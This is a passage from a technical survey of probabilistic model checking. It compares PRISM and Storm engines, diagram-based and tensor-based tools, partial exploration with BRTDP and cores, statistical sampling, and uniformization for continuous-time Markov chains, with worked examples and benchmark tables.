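| PRISM explicit, Storm sparse | Sparse matrix | Array |
| PRISM sparse | Diagram first, then sparse matrix | Array |
| Storm dd-to-sparse | Diagram first, then sparse matrix of the whole model | Array |
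| Storm hybrid | Diagram first, then sparse matrix of the part the question needs | Array |
| PRISM hybrid (the default) | Diagram | Array |
| PRISM MTBDD, Storm dd | Diagram | Diagram |

PRISM calls its sparse, hybrid and MTBDD engines symbolic because all three start by building a diagram. This can help a lot even if PRISM later expands the diagram. The graph search for states with probability 0 or 1, for example, needs no numbers, so it suits diagrams well. Hahn and Hartmanns explain PRISM's default engine by how poorly lists of values compress. With the hybrid engine, a model of twenty professors would still need 28 GB for each list of values, however small the diagram of the matrix.

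Storm's website recommends the dd engine for large models with some regular structure, such as symmetry, when the question involves little numerical work. The engine supports only discrete-time models. Storm's sparse engine supports all of the tool's model and question types.

### Where diagrams win and where they fail

Kwiatkowska reported in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (2004) that calculations entirely on MTBDDs had in some cases handled systems with more than 10 billion states, far too many for an explicit engine on an ordinary computer at the time. On many other models, however, these calculations were slow or infeasible, and the same routines on sparse matrices were often orders of magnitude faster. PRISM's developers designed the hybrid engine to close this gap. On typical examples, it could check models about ten times as large as sparse matrices allowed, at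 a similar speed.

Later comparisons also produced no overall winner. In the tests in *A storm is Coming* (2017), PRISM's sparse engine was typically faster than its MTBDD engine on continuous-time chains. Storm's hybrid engine tended to be faster than its dd engine, but on several large examples the hybrid engine ran out of resources and the dd engine finished. These tests measured only running times, so they don't show how much memory the diagrams saved.

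Holtzen and colleagues used Herman's protocol to test how much the outcome depends on regularity. In this protocol, a ring of identical processes flip coins until only one is the leader. If all the coins have the same bias, the model is highly symmetric and Storm's diagrams stay small. When each process had a different random bias, the symbolic engine ran out of memory with 17 and 19 processes, on a server with 512 GB. The sparse engine was unaffected, because it stores a number for each transition whether or not they are equal.

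Diagrams also failed on a much smaller model of eight queues with room for three tasks each, which has 4⁸ = 65,536 states. The diagram of the matrix was small, but the list of values contained too many different numbers to compress. A tool that handles a model with billions of states may therefore fail on a smaller one with less regular probabilities. Real components rarely have exactly the same failure rate, so a modeller who replaces rounded, equal rates with measured ones may lose the compression that made the model checkable.

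### Eliminating states during exploration

Hahn and Hartmanns combined diagrams with an explicit list in a way that uses each where it works well. They call the method "symblicit", a blend of symbolic and explicit. It has four steps:

1. Explore all reachable states, and store in a diagram only which states exist and how many predecessors each one has. In most models, these counts take few different values, so the diagram stays small.
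2. Explore the states again, and this time store their transitions explicitly.
3. As soon as the second exploration has covered all predecessors of a state, eliminate the state by connecting its predecessors directly to its successors.
4. At the end, only the initial state and the end states remain. Read the probability from the transitions between them.

For professor 1 alone, eliminating Doodling gives Away a direct transition to Done with probability 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24. The probability of staying in Away rises to 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.76. The tool then removes this loop by dividing the remaining probability by 1 − 0.76, which gives 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, so professor 1 is certain to answer eventually. This calculation doesn't iterate, so it needs no stopping rule, though it still has rounding error. Elimination preserves the probability of ever reaching a state, but not the number of steps needed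 to reach it.

Hahn and Hartmanns tested the method on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Three of their largest cases were:

| Model | States | Time | Most states stored explicitly | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction between sodium and chlorine | 1,000,000,001 | 5.2 hours | 5 | 25 MB |
| File transfer over an unreliable channel | 426,378,219 | 2.5 hours | 1,340 | 41 MB |
| Crowds protocol for anonymous browsing | 592,060 | 11 minutes | 44,104 | 9.2 GB |

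The sodium model has a billion states, but they form a line because each reaction changes the number of sodium atoms by one. The tool can therefore eliminate each state soon after reaching it. The sodium model has 1,700 times as many states as the Crowds model, but the Crowds model's peak memory was about 370 times as high. Many of the Crowds model's states stay in memory while the exploration continues, and each elimination adds transitions between the remaining ones.

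### A diagram of coin flips

Holtzen and colleagues avoid the problem of different probabilities by building a diagram of the paths that reach the target, in which each node stands for one random event, such as a coin flip. Their tool, Rubicon, translates a PRISM model into Dice, a programming language for probability calculations, and Dice builds the diagram.

For both professors to be Done within two steps, four coin flips must succeed, because both must notice the email in the first step and finish in the second. The diagram has one node for each flip and two leaves, true and false. Its only path to true has probability 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.048. The probabilities are on the branches instead of the leaves, so the diagram has the same size whether the professors are identical or all different. In the factory model, this means storing four probabilities per factory instead of a number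 of different probabilities that grows exponentially with the number of factories.

If the diagram tests the flips in the order they happen, its size grows at most linearly with the number of steps. But the bound also depends on the number of joint states, so the method can still run into state explosion. It works best when components are independent, or independent once some shared condition is fixed.

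On the factory model with ten steps, neither PRISM nor Storm could handle more than 15 factories within 30 minutes. Rubicon could handle models with about ten times as many states. It was also orders of magnitude faster than Storm when strikes depended on the weather, which all factories share. With 15 factories and 15 steps, Rubicon built its diagram in 40 seconds, while Storm's symbolic engine did not finish building its own within 30 minutes. Rubicon could then compute the answer for new strike probabilities in about a tenth of the time it took to build the diagram, because only the numbers on the branches change.

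Holtzen and colleagues found Rubicon uncompetitive on several standard benchmarks, including a leader election protocol, and its results on a file transfer protocol were mixed. It handles only Markov chains, and it can analyze only paths of limited length because a diagram can't represent infinitely many different flips.

### A table that never becomes a matrix

Li and colleagues' tool, Tessa, instead stores the probability of each joint state uncompressed in a tensor, a table with one dimension per variable. For two professors, this is a 3 × 3 table, and for twelve professors it has twelve dimensions of size 3. Tessa saves memory by keeping the transitions as a program that transforms the table, so it never builds the transition matrix.

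The table starts with probability 1 at (Away, Away). After one step, it contains 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 in the four states in which nobody is Done. One way to calculate the next step is to update one professor at a time:

1. For professor 1, the new Away row is 0.7 times the old Away row plus 0.2 times the old Doodling row. The new Doodling row is 0.3 times the old Away row, and the new Done row is the old Done row plus 0.8 times the old Doodling row.
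2. For professor 2, do the same with the columns, using 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in place of 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8.

After two steps, the table is:

| | Professor 2 Away | Professor 2 Doodling | Professor 2 Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 Away | 0.308 | 0.132 | 0.11 |
| Professor 1 Doodling | 0.1176 | 0.0504 | 0.042 |
| Professor 1 Done | 0.1344 | 0.0576 | 0.048 |

The bottom right entry is 0.048, the probability that both are Done, as in Rubicon's diagram. Tessa adds it to a running total, sets the entry to 0 and repeats. The third step adds 0.08256, which brings the total to the correct 0.13056. Li and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the standard step-bounded reachability probability for every model in their language, assuming exact arithmetic.

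For twelve professors, updating one professor at a time takes about 19 million multiplications per step, compared with 244 million for the sparse matrix. The bigger advantage is that the calculation consists of simple operations on long blocks of adjacent numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this kind of work, whereas sparse matrices and decision diagrams require jumps between distant places in memory. Tessa translates the model into JAX, a Python library for array calculations. XLA, a compiler developed for machine learning, then merges operations so that intermediate results use less memory.

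Li and colleagues cite earlier work on model checking with GPUs. Bošnački and others wrote their own GPU code for multiplying sparse matrices, and Heemstra and Wijs also moved state exploration to the GPU. These solvers suit models with few transitions per state, while Tessa suits models with many and doesn't require users to write GPU code.

### Tessa's results

Li and colleagues tested Tessa on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer GPU with 11 GB of memory. The other tools ran on an Intel Core i7 processor with 128 GB of memory. The three benchmarks came from Holtzen and colleagues' tests of Rubicon, so they were already known to be difficult for Storm.

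| Benchmark | Largest case that another tool solved | Speed-up over the fastest other tool | Speed-up over Storm's sparse engine with 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues | 10 queues | over 100 | about 40 |
| Factories with weather | 16 factories | over 100 | over 100 |
| Herman's protocol | 17 processes | over 100 | over 300 |

The fastest competitor was Geni, another tool that repurposes probabilistic programming, for the factories and Storm's symbolic engine for Herman's protocol. These models are hard because all components move at once, so each state has a very large number of successors. Their state counts are not large. Ten queues have about a million states, and 17 processes have 131,072.

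The experiments don't separate the speed-up due to the method from the speed-up due to the hardware. Li and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because each method ran on the hardware that suits it. A user with a GPU gets the full speed-up whatever its source, but the results don't show that tensors would beat Storm on the same processor.

Tessa's running time still grows exponentially with the number of components. On the 11 GB card, one table for 18 professors takes 3.1 GB and one for 19 takes 9.3 GB. Each step needs both the old table and the new one, so 18 professors is probably the limit. A card with nine times the memory would allow two more professors.

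A tensor also has an entry for every combination of values, including those that can never occur. The twenty processes in the first section have 3.5 billion combinations, of which only 11.5 million are reachable. Tessa's table would take 28 GB, while an explicit engine needs 92 MB to list the values of the reachable states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Storm generally uses less memory on sparse models, but they did not measure the difference.

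Because the translated model is an ordinary JAX program, JAX can also compute how the answer changes with each probability. Li and colleagues used this to search for unknown probabilities. They tested the search on a well-known chain that simulates a die with coin flips. It started from random biases for two coins and found the correct values of 0.5 within 100 steps, in a few seconds.

Like Rubicon, Tessa handles only step-bounded queries on Markov chains. It doesn't support MDPs, so it can't compute a worst case over all policies. A step-bounded result may also be a poor guide to the long run. On the two-armed chain with n = 30, the probability of reaching the goal within 500 steps is less than one in a million, although the chain eventually reaches it with probability 1/2. If the goal is a failure state, a certificate based on this result is valid only for a system that runs for at most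 500 steps.

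## A protocol whose answer depends on few of its states: partial exploration

The engines compared so far visit every reachable state, whether or not they compress the result. Some questions depend on only a small part of a model, and a tool that can prove this may skip the rest. The standard example is Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device join a network without a central server assigning addresses. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends several probes to check whether another device already uses it. If no answer arrives, it keeps the address. Messages can get lost, so two devices may end up with the same address. The analysis computes the worst-case probability of this.

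One benchmark model of the protocol, with 100 hosts, 15 probes and a 10% chance of losing a message, has 4.7 million states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) found in *Of Cores* that 766 of them are enough to compute any reachability probability in the model to within one millionth. Most of the others are reached only after several address collisions and lost messages in a row.

### Bounded real-time dynamic programming

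Brázdil and colleagues adapted a method from research on planning, called bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP). Like interval iteration, it keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state, but it updates only the states that simulated paths visit, and it builds the model as it goes:

1. Give every state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Goal states get 1 for both bounds, and dead ends get 0 for both as soon as the tool finds them.
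2. Start a path in the initial state. In each state, work out an upper bound for every action by averaging the upper bounds of its possible successors, weighted by their probabilities. Take the action with the highest result.
3. Among the possible successors of that action, move to the one with the widest gap between its bounds. Continue until the path reaches a goal state or a dead end.
4. Go back along the path from its last state to its first, and apply the Bellman update to both bounds of each state.
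5. Stop if the gap at the initial state is below the allowed error ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

The following table is a drastically simplified Zeroconf model with made-up numbers.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | pick | safe with probability 0.9799999, taken with 0.02, fault with 0.0000001 |
| taken | wait | second with probability 0.3, safe with 0.7 |
| taken | disconnect | offline with probability 0.05, safe with 0.95 |
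| second | wait | conflict with probability 0.3, safe with 0.7 |

In the state *taken*, another device already has the chosen address, and in the state *second*, the first probe has gone unanswered. The states *fault* and *offline* each lead into a further part of the model with a million states. The tool has to find the maximum probability of reaching *conflict*, with ε = 10⁻⁶.

Of the successors of start, taken and fault tie for the widest gap, which is 1. Suppose the path moves to taken. There, wait has upper bound 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3 and disconnect has 0.05, so the path follows wait to second and ends in conflict or safe. Going back along the path, the tool sets both bounds of second to 0.3 and both bounds of taken to 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09. The lower bound of start becomes 0.02 · 0.09 = 0.0018, and its upper bound becomes 0.0018001. The gap is now one ten-millionth, so the tool stops after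 a single path, without visiting any of the two million remaining states.

It could ignore the states behind offline because disconnect cannot be the best action. Even if every run that goes offline ended in a conflict, disconnect would give a conflict probability of only 0.05, less than the 0.09 that wait is known to give.

Partial exploration could ignore the states behind fault because at most one run in ten million reaches them. The answer is 0.0018 if all those runs end safely and 0.0018001 if they all end in a conflict, however many states are left unexplored. The same argument holds in any MDP if no policy can enter the unexplored part with probability above one in ten million. The argument relies on the modeller's estimate of that probability. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the ignored states could raise the answer from 0.0018 to 0.0028.

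The allowed error ε also has to be smaller than the probability in question. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a tool might return the interval from 0 to 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too wide to show whether a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. Brázdil and colleagues therefore used ε = 10⁻⁸ for Zeroconf, where the true values are very small.

If step 3 chose successors by the model's own probabilities, the path would end in safe 98 times out of 100 and yield no new information. The widest-gap rule avoids such states but does not account for how likely a successor is, so the path in the example could equally have gone to fault. Křetínský and Meggendorfer instead choose a successor at random, weighted by its probability times its upper bound. This favours taken over fault by 200,000 to 1, and it was the best rule overall in their tests.

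### Loops that trap the path

End components cause more trouble here than in interval iteration. In the four-state MDP with the loop between s and t, the action go has an upper bound of 1 and the exit has an upper bound of 0.5. A path that always takes the action with the highest upper bound moves between s and t forever and never reaches step 4.

A tool can merge all MECs before it starts only if it knows the whole model, which partial exploration is meant to avoid building. Brázdil and colleagues therefore search for end components during the exploration. When a path exceeds a certain length, the tool interrupts it and looks for end components among the states visited so far, treating every unvisited successor as a state with no way out. Any end component it finds uses only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in that component, so it is also an end component of the full model.

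The tool then merges the set into one state. If the set contains a goal state, both bounds become 1, and if it has neither a goal state nor an exit, both become 0. If later paths show that the merged state belongs to a larger end component, the tool merges again. The frequency of the search is tunable, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer report that it changed the running time significantly on some models.

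Loops can also produce a bad policy, even when the bounds are correct. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with one choice between two actions, a and b. Action a reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and a dead end otherwise. Action b returns to the same state with probability 3/4 and leads to the dead end with probability 1/4. The upper bound of b falls from 1 to 3/4 and then to 9/16. With ε = 0.1, the tool stops there and correctly reports that the maximum lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. But b still has the highest upper bound, and a policy that always takes b never reaches the goal. A policy that takes the action with the highest lower bound reaches the goal with at least the probability given by that bound.

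### Cores

BRTDP explores the states needed to answer one question, so a new question may need new states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer looked for a single set of states that could be used for every question. They define an ε-core as a set of states that no policy leaves with probability ε or more. The set of all reachable states is always a core, and the aim is to find a much smaller one.

In the simplified model with ε equal to one millionth, a core can omit the fault state but must contain the offline state, because a policy that disconnects reaches offline with probability 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.001. BRTDP could skip offline when the question was about conflicts, but not if the question were how likely the device is to lose its connection.

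Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved that a set of states is an ε-core if and only if ignoring the states outside it changes the maximum reachability probability by less than ε for every possible target. In the first version of their paper, they made the stronger claim that, apart from some corner cases, a tool needs a core even to answer a single question. They and the reviewers independently found that this was wrong, and the journal version gives a counterexample that works like the action disconnect. They rarely saw such a structure in their experiments.

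Finding a core of a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm finds the smallest one efficiently in all cases. Their algorithm instead finds a reasonably small core. It works like BRTDP but keeps only an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unvisited state from each state. It adds the states on each sampled path to the core, updates these bounds, and stops when the bound at the initial state falls below ε.

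PET, a model checker written in Java, implements BRTDP and cores, and later versions extend the approach to long-run average rewards. PET took part in the QComp competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2023.

### States visited and time saved

Brázdil and colleagues compared BRTDP with PRISM's sparse engine running plain value iteration. PRISM's times include building the model, and all times are in seconds.

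| Model (parameters) | States | PRISM | BRTDP, successor by probability | BRTDP, widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf (20, 10) | 3,001,911 | 129.9 | 7.40 | 1.47 |
| Zeroconf (20, 18) | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 |
| Wireless network (6) | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| FireWire (36, 280) | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 |
| `mer` (4500, 0.0001) | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 |
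| `mer` (4500, 0.9999) | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.84 |

On average, BRTDP visited about a thousandth of the states. The two `mer` rows differ only in one of the model's probabilities. When that probability is 0.0001, paths that follow the model's probabilities seldom visit some states that the bounds depend on, and the run takes six times as long. This hardly affects the widest-gap rule. The study tested a small selection of four models, and BRTDP was faster on all of them.

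For cores, Křetínský and Meggendorfer report both the number of states and the time. They set ε to one millionth and used one processor core and 8 GB of memory.

| Model (parameters) | All states | Time to build | States in the core | Time to find the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 5 probes | 496,291 | 13 s | 820 | 1 s |
| Zeroconf, 10 probes | 3.0 million | 77 s | 706 | 1 s |
| Zeroconf, 15 probes | 4.7 million | 120 s | 766 | 1 s |
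| File transfer, up to 10 retries | 2,933 | under 1 s | 1,437 | 1 s |
| File transfer, up to 1,000 retries | 261,323 | 8 s | 1,437 | 1 s |
| Wireless network | 345,000 | 8.2 s | 345,000 | 74 s |
| Cell cycle, 4 molecules | 431,101 | 18 s | none found in 15 minutes | – |

For Zeroconf and the file transfer, a larger parameter adds many states but hardly changes the core, because the new states are reached only after long series of failures. The file transfer model is a Markov chain, so partial exploration can save work even when there are no actions to rule out.

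### Models on which it gains nothing

Computing a core did not help with the wireless network, because the core contains every state and took nine times as long to find as the model took to build. Yet Brázdil and colleagues used BRTDP to answer a question about a wireless network model of the same size in half a second, compared with 7.35 seconds for PRISM. The likely reason for the difference is that an algorithm answering a single question can rule out many actions, whereas a core has to allow for all of them.

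Křetínský and Meggendorfer also tested models from the whole PRISM benchmark suite and concluded that small cores are "not too common" there. Most of these models describe abstract protocols whose many states come from the different orders in which parallel processes can take turns. A policy can choose any of these orders, so none is unlikely. In the FireWire protocol, for example, chance only decides between a fast and a slow mode, and both are fairly probable. Křetínský and Meggendorfer expect better results for models that include hardware failures, sensor noise or transmission errors.

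If a policy can reach one state of a maximal end component (MEC) with probability ε or more, every core has to contain the entire MEC, because the policy can go on from that state to all the others. A protocol that restarts after each round, or a reversible chemical reaction, often forms a single MEC, and its only core is then the full model.

In one model of a plane's flights, cosmic radiation flips a bit in the computer's memory with probability 10⁻¹⁰ on each flight, which starts a complicated recovery procedure. For one flight, a core of 6 states is enough, however many states the recovery has. If the plane flies back and forth forever, a bit flip is certain to happen eventually, so the core has to include states of the recovery procedure. In that case the algorithm found no core within 15 minutes, because its paths almost never reached those states.

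For such systems, Křetínský and Meggendorfer limit the number of steps. An n-step core is a set of states that every policy leaves within n steps with probability less than ε. A 100-step core needs only 33 states for the plane that keeps flying, 11,465 of 431,101 for the cell cycle model with 4 molecules, and 35,998 of 345,000 for the wireless network, although finding the wireless network's core took 46 seconds.

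A tool can then compute how likely the system is to leave an n-step core in a longer run. For the 100-step core of the wireless network, this probability levels off at about 0.017 and stays there even after 10,000 steps. Probabilities computed on this core for long runs are therefore off by at most about 0.017. That may be enough for a designer who wants an overview, but it is far too coarse to show that a failure's probability is below one in a million.

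Partial exploration may not be worth the extra work when value iteration can handle the whole model. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compared value iteration with BRTDP and with combinations of BRTDP and Monte Carlo tree search, which also sometimes tries actions that currently look worse. All times are in seconds.

| Model | Value iteration | BRTDP | Combination of tree search and BRTDP |
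|---|---|---|---|
| `consensus` | 1.13 | 6.15 | 6.48 |
| `leader` | 8.94 | 15.06 | 15.79 |
| `firewire` | 6.99 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| `zeroconf` | no result | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| `comp-zeroconf` | no result | no result | 29.55 |

Of the twelve models in the comparison, value iteration solved five, BRTDP nine and the combination in the last column all twelve.

### Sampling alone

BRTDP uses simulation only to choose which states to explore, and it computes the bounds from the exact transition probabilities. Statistical model checking instead simulates the model N times and reports the share of runs that reached the target as its answer. It needs to store only the current state of a run, so it can handle models of any size.

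Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. The probability that the reported share differs from the true probability by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, the tool needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the number of states. But an error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs, so an error of 0.001 requires about 1.8 million and an error of one millionth about 1.8 trillion.

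Each run also has to end, so most statistical methods handle only step-bounded or discounted properties. On the two-armed chain with n = 30, a run takes 1.6 billion steps on average, so 18,400 runs would take about 30 trillion steps.

Rare events are also hard to estimate by simulation. In the simplified Zeroconf model, 18,400 runs would contain about 33 conflicts, and the tool could only bound the probability between 0 and about 0.012. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million, an engineer would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

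Importance sampling reduces this number by making the rare event more frequent and correcting the estimate afterwards. In the simplified model, the simulator could raise the probability of taken from 0.02 to 0.5 and count each conflict as 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 of a conflict. Conflicts then occur in 4.5% of runs, and 0.045 · 0.04 gives the correct 0.0018. Choosing good substitute probabilities is harder in a large model, where it may be unclear which steps lead to the failure.

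To simulate an MDP, a tool also needs a policy. PRISM's simulator picks actions uniformly at random, so it can miss the worst case. Suppose a system fails only if an unpredictable environment makes the wrong one of two choices twenty times in a row. The maximum probability of failure is 1, but a simulator that chooses at random reaches the failure in about one run in a million. Other tools, such as modes in the Modest toolset, sample many policies and estimate the probability for each. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* notes that both approaches can only estimate a lower bound on the maximum, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability of failure.

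An upper bound can in principle be computed from samples alone. Brázdil and colleagues also presented a variant of their method for systems whose transition probabilities are unknown, but which a tool can run and reset any number of times. Given a limit on the number of states and actions and a lower limit on the smallest transition probability, the tool returns, with a chosen confidence, lower and upper bounds on the maximum over all policies. The 2024 version corrects the original proof, which had applied a statistical bound for independent events to dependent ones. It also describes the guarantees as mostly of theoretical value, because they require an impractical number of samples.

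## A repairable system in continuous time: CSL and uniformization

Engineers usually know how often something fails per hour, not per step. Suppose a system has two identical components and needs only one of them to work. Each component fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, so it lasts 100 hours on average. One engineer repairs one component at a time, at a rate of 1 per hour. The probability that both components are down at some point in the first 1,000 hours is about 0.18.

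### Rates, exit rates and the embedded chain

In a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), the waiting time in each state is exponentially distributed. The probability that an event with rate r has not happened after t hours is e^(−rt). If several events can happen in a state, the first one determines the next state. The sum of their rates is the state's exit rate, and each event comes first with probability equal to its rate divided by the exit rate.

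| Components down | Rates | Exit rate | Average stay | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 to state 1 | 0.02 | 50 hours | 1 |
| 1 | 1 to state 0, 0.01 to state 2 | 1.01 | 59 minutes | 0 with probability 100/101, 2 with 1/101 |
| 2 | 1 to state 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |

The last column describes the embedded chain, a discrete Markov chain that records the order in which states are visited but not the time spent in them. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a file format for exchanging models between model checkers, stores a CTMC as its embedded chain plus one exit rate per state.

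The exponential distribution has no memory, so a component that has run for 90 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one, and a repair that has taken three hours is no closer to completion. This assumption is often reasonable for electronic failures but less so for repairs. A modeller can split a repair into several exponential phases to get a more realistic distribution, but this adds states to the model.

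### Questions in CSL

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) extends PCTL to CTMCs. Its time bounds are real numbers, and it has an additional operator S for long-run probabilities. For the repairable system, a user could ask:

| Query | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F<=1000 both_down ]` | Both down at some moment in the first 1,000 hours | 0.176 |
| `P=? [ F[500,1000] both_down ]` | Both down at some moment between hours 500 and 1,000 | 0.093 |
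| `P=? [ F[1000,1000] both_down ]` | Both down exactly at hour 1,000 | 0.000196 |
| `S=? [ both_down ]` | Long-run share of time with both down | 0.000196 |
| `P=? [ F both_down ]` | Both down at some moment, without a time limit | 1 |

The first answer is 900 times the fourth because an outage lasts only an hour on average. The system is available 99.98% of the time, but it has a more than one in six chance of failing completely within its first six weeks. A safety claim therefore has to specify whether it is about availability or the probability of complete failure within a given period.

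The last query needs only the embedded chain and the discrete-time algorithms, according to RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking*. The queries with time bounds need a different method. The first published algorithm for CSL also allowed formulas that chain several until operators, each with its own time window. *Erratum to: Model-checking continuous-time Markov chains by Aziz et al* (2011) gives a four-state example where that algorithm returns 0.000918 instead of the correct probability, 0.00214. Most tools support only until formulas with two parts.

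### Uniformization

The standard method for time-bounded queries is uniformization, which *Birth-and-death Processes in Python* (2021) credits to Jensen (1953). It replaces the CTMC with a discrete-time chain and a random clock that ticks at the same rate in every state.

To find the probability of ever being in state 2 before the deadline, the tool first makes state 2 absorbing, which means that it removes all transitions out of it. Otherwise a repair could hide an outage that has already happened. It then takes five steps:

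1. Choose a rate q at least as large as every exit rate. Here the largest exit rate is 1.01, so q = 1.01.
2. Build a discrete chain that moves from s to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q, where R(s, s′) is the rate from s to s′, and otherwise stays in s.
3. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, compute pₖ, the probability that the discrete chain is in the target after k steps. Each step takes one multiplication of a list of probabilities by the transition matrix.
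4. Multiply each pₖ by the Poisson probability that the clock ticks exactly k times in t hours, and add up the results:

   probability = Σ e^(−qt) · (qt)ᵏ / k! · pₖ

5. Stop when the Poisson probabilities of all remaining terms add up to less than the permitted error ε.

In the example, the discrete chain moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 2/101 and stays in state 0 with probability 99/101. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 100/101 and to state 2 with probability 1/101.

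The discrete chain reproduces the original timing because most ticks in state 0 have no effect. Ticks come at a rate of 1.01 per hour, and each one causes a move with probability 2/101, so moves come at a rate of 1.01 · 2/101 = 0.02 per hour, as in the CTMC. The number of ticks doesn't depend on the states the chain visits, so the tool can compute the Poisson probabilities separately.

On average, the clock ticks 1.01 · 1,000 = 1,010 times in 1,000 hours. Some of the terms are:

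| Ticks k | pₖ | Poisson probability of k ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | about 10⁻⁴³³ |
| 900 | 0.1588 | 0.00003 |
| 1,010 | 0.1764 | 0.01255 |
| 1,100 | 0.1905 | 0.00024 |

The terms from k = 858 to k = 1,170 account for all but a millionth of the total Poisson probability. Since every pₖ lies between 0 and 1, leaving out the other terms lowers the answer by at most one millionth. The result is 0.1764. The tool has to calculate the earlier pₖ to get to p₈₅₈, so it takes 1,170 steps. With five nonzero entries in the matrix, that is fewer than 6,000 multiplications.

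In general, the work is the number of nonzero matrix entries times the number of steps, as *Multi-step Uniformization with Steady-State Detection in Nonstationary M/M/s Queuing Systems* (2014) states. Reducing the error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ takes only about 50 more steps, whereas a simulation would need 100 million times as many runs. The Poisson distribution determines the number of steps in advance, so uniformization doesn't need a guess about when the values have settled. Dave Parker's lecture slides on probabilistic model checking (2011) state that using the discrete chain's matrix is numerically more stable than using the rates directly, because all the matrix's entries lie between 0 and 1.

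### How Fox and Glynn compute the weights

A program can't simply evaluate the formula for the Poisson probabilities. In the example, its first factor is e⁻¹⁰¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁹, which is too small for double precision. The computer would round it to 0, and every weight would be 0. Fox and Glynn (1988), in *Computing Poisson Probabilities*, solved the problem by starting in the middle of the distribution. With λ = qt, the algorithm works as follows:

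1. Use proven bounds on the tails of the Poisson distribution to find a first term L and a last term R, so that the terms outside this range have a total probability of at most ε.
2. Give the most likely number of ticks, m, a large arbitrary weight w(m). In the example, m is 1,010.
3. Work downwards to L with w(k − 1) = w(k) · k/λ and upwards to R with w(k + 1) = w(k) · λ/(k + 1).
4. Add up all the weights to get W, and use w(k)/W as the probability of k ticks.

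Step 4 adds the smallest weights first, because adding from left to right could make the running total so large that the small weights at the end would be lost to rounding. Dividing by W makes the remaining weights slightly too large, so Fox and Glynn prove an error bound of 2ε for the final answer instead of ε.

Their bounds are simple to calculate and somewhat cautious. With ε at one millionth, they give a range of about 850 to 1,240 for the example, compared with 858 to 1,170 above. The number of weights grows with the square root of λ, but the number of matrix multiplications grows with λ, so the multiplications take almost all the time for a large model.

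### Fast and slow rates in one model

The number of steps is roughly the fastest exit rate times the time bound. Suppose an automatic restart replaces the engineer and takes one second on average, a rate of 3,600 per hour. For the same 1,000 hours, uniformization then needs about 3.6 million steps. The chain stays in state 0 for nearly all of them, because failures are as rare as before. Models with such different rates are called stiff. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2024 survey of tools, the typical example is chemical reactions in cells, since many reactions run at once at very different speeds.

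One remedy is adaptive uniformization, which *On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* (2013) describes. This method uses a rate that depends on the states the system can have reached after a given number of steps. The ticks then no longer follow a Poisson distribution, and their probabilities take more computation. Adaptive uniformization would barely help with the repairable system, because that system can reach state 1, which has the highest exit rate, after a single step.

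Another remedy is steady-state detection, in which the tool reuses the list of probabilities for all remaining steps once the list stops changing. This has the same problem as value iteration's stopping rule. In the example, no probability changes by more than 0.0004 in the second step, so a tool that ignored changes below 0.001 would stop there and return 0.0002 instead of 0.1764.

### From until formulas to a single point in time

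Uniformization computes where a chain is at a given time. A time-bounded until formula asks about the whole path up to that time, but a tool can remove the difference by changing the chain. To check `A U<=t B`, it makes two kinds of states absorbing:

- states that satisfy B, because the formula is already true there
- states that satisfy neither A nor B, because the formula can no longer become true

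The probability of the formula is then the probability that the changed chain is in a B state at time t.

For example, suppose one component has just failed, and the operator wants to know how likely the engineer is to repair it within eight hours and before the other one fails. The formula is `P=? [ one_down U<=8 all_up ]`. States 0 and 2 become absorbing, and the chain leaves state 1 at rate 1.01. The probability is 100/101 · (1 − e^(−8.08)) ≈ 0.9898.

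The tool handles a time window in two phases. For the window from hour 500 to hour 1,000, it first runs the original chain for 500 hours, because an outage before the window doesn't count. It then makes state 2 absorbing and runs the changed chain for another 500 hours, starting from the distribution at hour 500.

### Long-run probabilities with a proven error

The embedded chain gives the wrong answer to the query `S=? [ both_down ]`. It spends 1/202 of its steps (about 0.005) in state 2, which is 25 times the true share of time, because it counts a 50-hour stay in state 0 as one step. The uniformized chain gives the correct share because its ticks come at the same rate in every state.

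To compute the share, a tool restores the repair from state 2 and calculates, for each starting state, the probability of being in state 2 after k steps:

| Steps k | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
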